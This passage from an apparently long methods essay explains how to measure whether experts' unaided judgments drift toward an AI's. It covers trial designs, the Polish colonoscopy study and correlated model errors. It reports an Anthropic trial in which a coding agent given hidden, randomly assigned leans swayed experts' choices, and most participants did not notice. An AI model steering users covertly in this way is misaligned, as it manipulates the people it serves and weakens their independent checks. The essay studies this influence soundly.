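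In period 3, Gita and Hal have still never had the AI. Comparing them with Cara, who has just lost it, gives the skilling effect, and comparing them with Finn, who is using it for the first time, gives the immediate effect. Ana and Ben have had the AI throughout, so comparing them with Finn gives the habituation effect, and comparing them with Gita and Hal gives the global effect.

A real trial would need many people in each row. Wang and Baiocchi's formula balances the precision of all four estimates. Under this formula, a four-period trial with 100 reviewers would assign about 18 to no help, 15 to constant help, 39 to a delayed start and 28 to an early stop. Only about ten people would lose the AI in any one period, so each period's estimate of the skilling effect would be noisy.

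A study that measures only drift can be simpler. Researchers could randomly assign half the reviewers to constant AI help and half to none, then have everyone complete a short unaided session every few months. Each session briefly takes the AI away from the exposed reviewers, which is necessary to measure the skilling effect, and every reviewer contributes to the estimate. Staggering when reviewers stop using the AI would still help show how long drift lasts.

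Few trials have looked for changes of this kind. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 51 of 274 trials dealt with changing behaviour, although every trial exposed at least some people to the algorithm repeatedly. Two used a stepped wedge design. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI tool did the initial search and classification, and Wang corrected 36 of its entries on this point.

### Why randomising case by case hides drift

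In 52 of the trials, researchers randomised AI help decision by decision, so each person had it on some cases and not on others. This soon leaves almost no one unexposed, and nearly all the unaided decisions come from people who have already used the AI. If a reviewer has help on a random half of her cases, her chance of reaching the eleventh case without having had any is about 1 in 1,000.

Wang and Baiocchi show that this design can give a wrong estimate of the AI's benefit even if unaided decisions don't change. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of two-option cases. Seeing its advice raises agreement by 10 points at first, and long, constant exposure adds another 20. If reviewers are equally likely to follow good and bad advice, each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy, so constant help raises accuracy by 24 points. Reviewers in the trial have help on only half their cases.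 They get half the exposure, which adds 10 points of agreement instead of 20, so the measured gain is 16 points.

Drift adds another error. Suppose reviewers who have never used the AI match it on 70% of cases. After months of case-by-case help, they match it on 76% of cases without help and 90% with help. The trial would measure a 14-point increase in agreement from showing the AI's answers, although the increase over never having used the AI is 20 points. It would miss the six points of drift because they are already in its baseline.

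The double wedge avoids this bias but gives noisier estimates of the global effect. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, it needed more than about 175 people to be more accurate than case-by-case randomisation when long exposure added 20 points of agreement, and more than about 3,700 when it added 5. The median trial in their review had 89 people. Even on a small budget, though, case-by-case randomisation is a poor choice for a drift study because it provides no direct way to estimate the skilling effect.

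### When the AI changes or colleagues talk

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed and gives a single recommended decision. They acknowledge that language models don't fit this assumption, because their answers depend on the user's prompts and can adapt to the user's preferences. Even if researchers score everyone against the same frozen reference model, two reviewers with the same assistant may have seen different advice. And if the developer updates the assistant halfway through a double wedge, reviewers who started early and late differ in which versions they used as well as in how long they used them. Researchers should freeze the assistant too if they can, or else save the advice each reviewer saw.

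The framework also assumes that one reviewer's AI use doesn't affect another's decisions, which is doubtful in a hospital where people discuss cases over lunch. If exposure raises agreement by six points and unexposed colleagues pick up a third of that through conversation, the comparison would show only four points. Spillover can also inflate the estimate, for example if unexposed reviewers hear complaints about the AI and start avoiding the answers they expect from it.

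Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites when people are likely to influence one another, as researchers did in 11 of the 274 trials. This reduces precision because reviewers at one hospital tend to resemble one another, so ten hospitals with ten reviewers each provide less information than 100 unconnected reviewers. Researchers can also measure the spillover by giving AI to only half the reviewers at some hospitals and to none of the reviewers at others, then comparing unexposed reviewers at the two kinds of hospital.

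The comparison also assumes that expecting to get the AI doesn't affect reviewers' current decisions. A reviewer who knows that the AI will arrive next month may start reading about it or practising harder. Researchers can reduce this problem by announcing each reviewer's start date as late as possible.

### When researchers can't randomise

Hospitals usually decide when to introduce an AI, so researchers have to work with the groups that result. The standard method is difference in differences, which compares the change among exposed reviewers with the change among unexposed ones. The figures below are invented.

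| Unaided agreement with the AI | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed reviewers | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Unexposed reviewers | 70% | 76% | 6 points |

The estimated effect of exposure is 10 − 6, or 4 points. This is correct only if the exposed reviewers' agreement would also have risen by six points without the AI. That assumption can fail if the hospitals that adopt AI first also have younger staff or spend more on training. Measuring agreement in several sessions before the AI arrives helps test it. If the exposed reviewers' agreement was already rising one point a year faster than the unexposed reviewers', and the two measurements are two years apart, that trend would account for two of the four points.

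The groups should also start with similar rates of agreement with the AI. Otherwise, which group moved more can depend on the scale used, and the data can't show which scale is right. Suppose agreement rises from 85% to 90% among exposed reviewers and from 70% to 76% among the others. The exposed reviewers moved less in percentage points, but their odds of agreeing with the AI rose by 59%, compared with 36% for the others.

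In a staggered rollout, hospitals adopt the AI at different dates, which gives researchers several comparisons instead of one. But the usual regression for such data can misestimate the effect of exposure. Suppose reviewers at one hospital began using the AI in 2024 and have drifted four points a year since. Another hospital adopts it in 2026, and its reviewers also drift four points that year. If the early adopter serves as the comparison, exposure appears to have had no effect. *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025), a study of industry in Puerto Rico, explains that such "forbidden comparisons" can bias the regression when effects vary.

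The solution is to compare each adopting hospital only with hospitals that have not yet adopted the AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, similarly uses only data from projects without Cursor, including adopters' earlier data, to predict what would have happened without the tool. Hospitals that already had the AI when the study began should not serve as controls either, and *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) drops such groups altogether. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) warns that once everyone has adopted, these methods can't recover later effects without further assumptions. If the last hospital adopts the AI in year three, for example, measuring drift in year five would require such assumptions.

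Without a comparison group, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They measure agreement many times before and after the AI is introduced, then test for a sudden jump or a steeper trend. Influence that builds up with exposure should appear mainly as a steeper trend, while a sudden jump may point to a change in the cases or the records. The method cannot separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time.

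### The Polish colonoscopy study as a test case

The best-known evidence on unaided work after AI use is a simpler before-and-after comparison. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied examinations between September 2021 and March 2022. Doctors working without the AI found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

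The workload rose at the same time, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, including 734 done with the AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within six weeks of the AI's arrival at the centres, which left room for more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested busier doctors might have had less time or been more tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might just have changed their habits.

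The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detection were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. Age and sex therefore don't explain the fall, but other differences might. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, and people from a waiting list could have had a lower risk for reasons nobody recorded.

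Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, of 8.4 and 12.1 points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although these growths were too rare for the data to rule out a moderate decline.

The study's biggest gap is the lack of an unexposed group. Doctors who worked without the AI on Tuesday may have used it on Monday. Polish centres without the AI would have been a valuable comparison, because the national suspension of screening affected them too. If detection had fallen by four points at those centres, the estimated effect of the AI would be a drop of two points instead of six.

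The figures also illustrate the problem with randomising by day or by case. Detection was 28.4% before anyone used the AI. After the AI arrived, detection was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later figures makes the AI seem to add about three points, although both are below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the control groups had already lost skill. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had been exposed to AI.

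In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead interpret the fall as skill reallocation, in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on other parts of the job. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials with proper control conditions.

Even a flawless version of the study would not measure drift toward the AI. Per 1,000 patients, the doctors found growths in about 60 fewer after the AI arrived. Suppose the patients were otherwise the same and the doctors missed growths in those 60. The doctors' agreement with the AI would have fallen by four percentage points if the AI would have marked growths in 50 of the 60, and risen by four points if it would have missed growths in 50. The first is more likely, since the AI is designed to mark such growths, so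 the doctors may well have moved away from it.

### How long to wait before testing

Crossover trials, in which each person tries several treatments in turn, often include a washout period, a break that lets the effect of one treatment fade before the next begins. In the 66 crossover trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, people worked both with and without an algorithm. If drift outlasts the break, it contaminates the unaided phase and biases the estimate of the algorithm's effect. Researchers studying drift want to measure that lasting influence, so the length of the break determines which question they answer.

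Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why they found no loss of skill in Norway. They tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss may have disappeared once the AI was gone. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, detection went from 28.3% to 27.2%, and by a rough calculation the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Among the seven less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

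Doctors can also keep their skills while AI remains in use nearby. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without the AI did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors but was not randomised. Pedersen and colleagues note that learning over such a long period makes this result hard to interpret too.

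A drift study should test reviewers after breaks from the AI of several lengths, such as one day, two weeks and three months. The staggered stops in a double wedge make this possible. In the grid above, Dev's judgments in periods 2, 3 and 4 show whether his agreement with the AI falls back toward that of people who never used it. The one-day result matters most to a hospital whose reviewers use the AI every day, since they will rarely have a long enough break to recover. Drift that disappears after three months without the AI would still weaken their checks all year.

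Unplanned outages also let researchers test people's unaided judgments soon after they have used AI. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes a workplace where an AI system that suggested answers to workers sometimes failed. During these outages, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who had never had it, which suggests that using it had improved their skills. To look for drift, researchers could later run the same version of the AI on the cases people handled during an outage and compare its answers with theirs. They would need to check that people had not postponed the difficult cases until the system returned.

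### Dropout and the shrinking unexposed group

Some people no longer want to work without AI, even for a study. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in which 57 software developers submitted tasks and then learned whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than in its earlier study declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

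METR was measuring speed, but similar refusals could hide drift. Suppose five of 20 exposed reviewers have moved 12 points toward the AI and the other 15 have not moved, so the average shift is three points. If four of the five who moved refuse the final session because they dislike working without the AI, the average shift among the remaining 16 is 0.75 points. Researchers should report how many people drop out of each group and compare the dropouts' earlier scores with those of the reviewers who stayed. They should also keep inviting reviewers who have stopped using the AI or left the hospital.

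Giving everyone the same fixed cases prevents people from withholding the tasks they would rather do with AI, but they can still refuse to take part. METR is considering shorter experiments and higher pay, which would both suit a drift study. It is also considering assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this to reduce bias from which tasks people submit but increase bias from who takes part, since heavy AI users would be unwilling to risk losing AI altogether.

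Unexposed experts are becoming harder to find. Those who remain may be sceptics, people near retirement or staff at hospitals that can't afford the software, and their judgments could change differently from those of early adopters for reasons other than AI exposure. Some will also use a chatbot at home, so researchers need to ask about AI use outside work. A hospital that has not yet introduced an AI can first collect several sessions of unaided judgments, then randomly choose which reviewers get the AI a year later than the others.

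## Separating AI influence from shared training, common evidence and learning

Even without unexposed reviewers, researchers can narrow down the causes of a shift in judgment, because the rival explanations predict movement on different cases.

### Shared training

If reviewers agree with an AI because both learned from the same textbooks and labels, that agreement should appear in sessions held before the reviewers ever use the AI. Spiro compared the average errors of forecasters and language models in five subject areas. On technology questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd had overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25.0 percentage points. Language models, which answered technology questions years later, overestimated it by 24.9 points. Across the five areas, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few for a firm estimate, but the forecasters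 could hardly have picked up these errors from chatbots that weren't yet available.

A baseline helps only if it is measured before reviewers are exposed to AI. A radiologist who first uses her hospital's AI in 2027 may have been asking a chatbot about scans since 2023. Shared training can also raise agreement with the AI after the baseline, for example if the whole panel takes a refresher course based on the same textbooks the model was trained on.

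Comparison models, which are AIs the reviewers have never used, can help show whether a refresher course or the reviewers' own AI caused a rise in agreement with that AI. Researchers score these models on the same cases as the reference model. If the course caused the rise, reviewers should move about equally toward several models with similar training. If their own AI caused it, they should move toward that one most.

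This test weakens when the models give similar answers. Suppose each case has two options, and the influence of the reviewers' own AI makes them switch to its answer on 6% of cases. Each switch also raises agreement with the comparison model if the two models agree on that case, and lowers it if they don't. If the models agree on 90% of the switched cases, agreement rises by 6 points with the reviewers' own AI and by 4.8 points with the comparison model, a gap of only 1.2 points.

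Researchers should concentrate on cases where the two models disagree, because a reviewer who moves toward one model then moves away from the other. But if the models agree on 90% of cases, researchers need 1,000 cases to find 100 disagreements. They should select these cases using only the stored AI answers, because selecting by the reviewers' answers would bring back regression to the mean.

Models from different developers may be less independent than they look. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites research that found 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were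 not clearly more alike within model families than between them. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found very similar errors among some related models, including two versions of Meta's Llama that gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Like Goel and colleagues, it found that better models tend to share more errors.

Researchers should therefore measure the overlap on their own cases before choosing a comparison model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has a suitable measure:

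wrong-answer overlap = pairings in which both give the same wrong answer / pairings in which at least one is wrong

Each model answers every question five times, so two models' answers form 25 pairs per question. Suppose the correct answer is A. One model answers B four times and A once, and the other answers B three times, C once and A once. Both give the same wrong answer in 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and at least one is wrong in 24, so the overlap is 50%. A corrected version of this measure adjusts for the two models' error rates and for how often other models give the same wrong answer.

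The ideal comparison model is about as accurate as the reference model but overlaps little with it. A much weaker model is a poor baseline because reviewers who simply improved would move toward the reference model and away from the weaker one. If accurate models share more errors, the ideal model will be hard to find, and researchers may have to use several imperfect ones.

### Common evidence

New facts can lead reviewers and an AI to the same answer independently. If so, reviewers who saw the same facts but not the AI's answers should shift just as far, and neither group's judgments should shift on cases the facts don't affect. Researchers need to record when each guideline, major study or safety warning appeared and when each group of reviewers received it. A guideline published in June can't explain a rise in agreement with the AI that began in January, unless a draft was already circulating.

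The invented figures below show how far two groups moved after a new guideline on lung nodules.

| Rise in agreement with the AI | Cases the guideline covers | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed reviewers | 10 points | 4 points |
| Unexposed reviewers | 7 points | 0 points |

The guideline plausibly accounts for 7 of the 10 points on the cases it covers. The difference in differences is 3 points on those cases and 4 points on the others, so exposed reviewers moved about the same extra distance whether or not the guideline applied.

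This test can fail if reviewers learn of the guideline from the AI. Exposed reviewers would then change their judgments first, and the gap between the groups would look like AI influence even if the unexposed group caught up after reading the same guideline three months later. Following both groups for longer would show whether the gap closes. A guideline can also affect cases outside its scope, for example by making doctors more cautious about every scan.

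Without an unexposed group, researchers can try to adjust for the evidence statistically. Spiro did this by using what eventually happened as a stand-in for the facts that forecasters had received:

change in forecast = b₀ + b₁ (outcome − old forecast) + b₂ (models' answer − old forecast)

The estimate of b₂ was 0.023. This means that when the models' answer was 10 points above the old forecast, the crowd moved about 0.2 points toward it beyond what the outcome explained (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7 points). A study of this size would detect a true effect of that size only 23% of the time.

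An outcome is an imperfect proxy for the evidence forecasters had. A forecaster who raises their estimate of the chance of a flood from 10% to 40% after a week of rain has responded sensibly even if no flood comes. The adjustment can also hide AI influence, because it counts movement toward the truth as a response to evidence even when forecasters got the right answer from an AI. Because the old forecast appears in all three differences, regression to the mean could look like movement toward the outcome, the models or both.

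### Genuine learning

Reviewers who improve through practice, feedback or study should agree with the AI more often on cases it gets right and, if anything, less often on cases it gets wrong. Verified AI errors are therefore the natural way to test for AI influence. If reviewers make the same errors as the AI more often over time on a fixed set of cases, better judgment is hard to accept as the explanation.

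Reviewers' shared-error rate with an AI can rise even if the AI has not influenced them. Suppose trainees learn from a textbook that lung nodules with spiky edges are usually malignant. They will classify more nodules correctly, but they may also start to mistake spiky patches of inflammation for cancer. An AI that learned the same pattern from old scans may make the same mistake, which would raise their shared-error rate. The same increase would appear among trainees who used the book without the AI, and when trainees were compared with other models that had learned the pattern.

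Mistakes in the answer key can make improvement look like drift. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of its questions. Even a 2% error rate matters when the AI is accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 two-option cases, and the key is wrong on 2% of the cases the AI gets right and 2% of those it gets wrong. The key will mark 19 of the AI's correct answers as errors and one of its 50 real errors as correct. The AI would be right in 19 of the 68 apparent errors (28%), and reviewers who became more accurate would appear to repeat more of those 19. Before the study begins, researchers should have a second group of experts check every apparent AI error without seeing the AI's answers.

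A preference peculiar to one AI is another useful marker, since neither good practice nor shared training would lead reviewers to it. Schipper (2026), in *Nobody asked for it*, gave 23 coding models the same three tasks and found that each line of models had a recognisable set of preferred tools. If code reviewers who worked with one model began recommending its preferred tools in unaided reviews, and reviewers who worked with another didn't, general improvement would be an unlikely explanation. Some habits are too common to identify one model. In 69 of 83 runs through the companies' programming interfaces, the models added a field that nobody had requested, recording when each item was created, and plenty of programmers do the same.

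As with other indices, researchers have to choose which AI preferences to track before looking at the reviewers' later work. Preferences also spread among people, so a tool may become popular because a conference speaker praised it. The AI's preference may also be well founded, in which case a reviewer could have reached it independently.

### The limits of observation

All these tests are weaker when reviewers choose how much to use the AI. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) examines a similar problem among friends. If Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows, Ian may be copying him (contagion). They may have become friends because they both love thrills (homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties). Or they may both be jumping because the bridge is collapsing. These possibilities correspond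 roughly to AI influence, shared training and common evidence.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unmeasured trait affects both who becomes friends and how they later behave, observational data can't separate contagion from homophily without strong assumptions. Adjusting for the friends' earlier behaviour doesn't solve the problem.

Heavy users of an AI can seem to drift toward it even when it has no effect on their judgment. Suppose every reviewer on a panel starts out agreeing with the AI in 75% of cases. Half of them follow new guidelines closely, which raises their agreement to 85% whether or not they use the AI. The others stay at 75%. If 80% of the guideline followers but only 20% of the others choose to use the AI heavily, agreement will rise by eight points among heavy users and two among light users. The six-point difference looks like an effect of the AI but comes entirely from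 the guidelines. Comparing baselines would not reveal this, because both groups started at 75%.

Measuring the trait would solve the problem, because researchers could then compare heavy and light users who share it. Among guideline followers, heavy and light users both rise by ten points, and among the others neither group moves. But researchers can only make this comparison for traits they have thought of and measured well.

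Comparison models work like a method from a study by Elwert and Christakis, which Shalizi and Thomas describe in a footnote. To estimate how much one person, Joey, influenced another, Ian, the method adds a third person who resembles Ian as much as Joey does but can't have influenced him. If Ian's link to Joey is stronger than his link to the third person, the difference is presumably due to influence. The method requires the two resemblances to be equal, which may not hold for AI models if reviewers chose their own. For example, doctors who are already becoming more cautious may choose the more cautious of two AI products and then appear to drift toward it.

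In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. People may follow their group's average behaviour, but their own behaviour is part of that average, so it is hard to tell how much of any change comes from the group. Suppose every reviewer in a department moves four points toward the AI. The AI may have moved each of them four points directly, or it may have moved each of them two points directly, with the other two coming from each reviewer following half of the department's average movement (2 + ½ × 4 = 4). Both accounts fit the department's figures, but they imply different outcomes for a reviewer who stops using the AI and keeps working with the same colleagues.

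### A trial that assigned the AI's preferences by coin flip

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by assigning the AI's preference at random. Anthropic did this in a trial published in October 2026. The trial's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), begins with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption with 50 people trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect.

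Each participant used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyze data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate the effect of an advisory service on the farms' productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end the service. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, and each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

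For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, called its assigned lean. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option and make the strongest honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the pairs of options, and 新智元 gives the share of participants who followed the lean on each analytical decision.

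| Decision | Options | Followed the lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Overall, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the lean had no effect. Some people would have picked the same option without the lean, so Herdağdelen and colleagues also calculated how much the lean changed the chance of choosing an option. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

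In 38 instances, participants stated a preference before the agent made a recommendation. They switched 60% of the time when the recommendation differed from their preference and 6% of the time when it matched. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan before using the agent. The agent then gave arguments against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

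The lean had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the leans on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a good reason for drift studies to score the steps leading to a verdict as well as the verdict.

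Participants later explained their choices without access to the conversation. In these explanations, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Confidence ratings didn't indicate who had been influenced either. According to 新智元, participants who followed the agent's lean every time averaged 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for those who resisted at least once.

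### Why the coin matters

Randomisation controls for shared training because the coin flips were unrelated to what participants had learned. An analyst taught to prefer yield per hectare was as likely to get an agent that favoured it as one that opposed it. Common evidence and general improvement can't explain the result either. Participants received the same data and brief whichever way the coin landed, and better analysts have no reason to prefer whichever option it picked. A participant may have learned a good argument from the agent, but she would probably have heard a good argument for the other side if the coin had landed differently.

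The effect is also so large that chance is an implausible explanation. KIberblick's German account, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration would seriously weaken a borderline result, but a 72-point effect hardly depends on which reasonable analysis the researchers chose.

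It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary work. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and the trial used a single task with artificial data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that experience and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the effect. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

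An agent without an assigned lean may still have one. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without instructions to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, the agent pushed different analysts in different directions, set by coin flips, but an ordinary model would push them all the same way. Suppose analysts would otherwise split evenly on a decision, so that any two agree half the time. If each independently chose the same model's preferred option 86% of the time, two of them would agree 76% of the time. A manager might take their agreement as independent confirmation.

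The trial also included 11 analysts who worked without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used it found serious errors in 6 of these 11 analyses and in 3 of the 50 done with AI. According to 新智元, the 11 chose to work without AI, so the difference may reflect which analysts made that choice, a problem that the coin flips avoid.

### Extending the trial to drift

The Anthropic trial measured choices that people made with the agent present, so it is evidence of reliance, not lasting drift. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the agent persuaded participants or they just went along with it. The difference matters for drift because an analyst who found the agent's suggestion convincing might repeat it next month, while one who accepted it to save time has little reason to. The explanations written from memory show that people remembered many of the agent's arguments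 for at least a few minutes, but not whether anyone would apply them to another case.

To find out, researchers could invite the same analysts back several weeks later to work alone on new data, perhaps about a training scheme for fishing crews. The analysts would again have to decide whether to weight each crew equally or by the size of its catch. The researchers would then check whether their choices still followed the lean that each analyst's agent had weeks earlier. Suppose option A is equal weighting. If 58% choose A after working with an agent that favoured A, and 46% choose A after working with one that favoured B, then:

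effect of the lean = 58% − 46% = 12 percentage points

agreement with the lean = ½ (58% + 54%) = 56%

The 54% is the share of people who chose B after a B lean. When equal numbers of people receive each lean, agreement is 50% plus half the effect, so the 72-point effect in the Anthropic trial corresponds to 86% agreement. Even 56% agreement, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, means the coin flip changed the later choices of at least 12% of people.

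The effect is safer to report than agreement, which can mislead when the leans are unbalanced. Suppose 70% of reviewers choose A whichever option the AI favoured, and three quarters of all reviewers got an A lean. Agreement would be 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%, even though the lean had no effect.

A residual effect of 12 points would also be hard to detect in a trial as small as Anthropic's. If 50 people made four decisions each, and the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 26 points. Adding decisions with separately assigned leans would narrow this interval. Comparing these results with a group that never worked with an agent would show whether both leans had an effect. If 52% of that group chose A, each lean shifted choices by six points, whereas a figure of 57% would mean that nearly all the effect came from the agents that favoured B.

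Researchers would normally tell participants about the hidden leans when the trial ended, but here they would have to wait until after the last unaided session, because anyone who knew would try to correct for the lean. Colleagues who discussed the task could also spoil the test by passing on each other's leans. Researchers should analyse people according to the lean the coin assigned, even if the agent switched sides during the work, because the agents that switched may have been those with the most sceptical users.

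If reviewers still favored the AI's randomly assigned side weeks later, that would establish that the AI's lean caused the effect. But they may have forgotten the argument and simply be repeating their earlier choice. To test whether it matters that the argument came from an AI, researchers could give another group the same arguments in a memo from a colleague, again with randomly assigned sides.

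A more basic limit of assigned leans is that researchers working with real patients can ethically assign only preferences between acceptable options. A doctor might adopt an AI's harmless preference for one of two follow-up schedules and still notice when the AI misses a tumour. Vicente and Matute did assign an error, but in an invented task where nobody could be harmed. A drift study therefore needs assigned leans to establish what caused the drift and verified AI errors to measure the harm.

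### Does learning something true count as influence?

Suppose a radiologist learns from an AI that small, smooth nodules are almost always harmless, and she stops recommending biopsies for them. What she learned is correct, and her unaided judgments now match the AI's more often.

One answer is that this is influence, because without the AI she would have judged differently. The AI's errors can follow from a pattern that is generally true. Suppose two of 100 such nodules are malignant and the AI calls all 100 harmless. Before the radiologist learned the pattern, she flagged 20 of them, including one of the cancers, so she raised 19 false alarms and missed one cancer. Now she flags none. Her accuracy on these nodules has risen from 80% to 98%, but she now makes both of the AI's errors instead of only one.

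The other answer is that she has learned some medicine. We don't say that a student loses her independence when she learns something true from a textbook. If she understands why smooth nodules are usually harmless and can recognise exceptions, the belief is her own, wherever she learned it. Treating it as contamination would also give hospitals a reason to keep their doctors from learning.

The first answer is more useful for checking an AI, because the hospital needs to know how many of the AI's errors its reviewers will catch. But that doesn't mean the hospital should try to undo the learning. Having 19 fewer unnecessary biopsies may be worth a great deal, and a second check aimed at smooth nodules might find the missed cancer.

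The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. "Genuine learning" here means improvement from sources other than the AI.

| Test | AI influence | Shared training | Common evidence | Genuine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions before exposure | Agreement starts to rise after exposure | Agreement is already high | Agreement rises when the evidence arrives | Agreement may already be rising |
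| Cases where the reviewers' AI and a comparison model disagree | Movement toward the reviewers' AI | No special movement toward the reviewers' AI | Movement toward the model that fits the new facts | Movement toward the model that is right |
| Unexposed reviewers | Little movement, unless colleagues pass it on | Similar agreement | Equal movement if they saw the same facts | Equal movement if they had the same practice and feedback |
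| Cases the new evidence doesn't affect | Movement is possible | No special movement | No movement | Movement is possible |
| Verified AI errors | Reviewers repeat more of them | Reviewers repeat some from the start | No increase, unless the evidence is misleading | Reviewers usually repeat fewer |
| Preferences peculiar to the AI | Reviewers adopt some | Reviewers don't adopt them | Reviewers don't adopt them | Reviewers don't adopt them, unless there is a good reason to |
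| Randomly assigned lean, tested later without AI | Choices follow the lean | No link to the lean | No link to the lean | No link to the lean |
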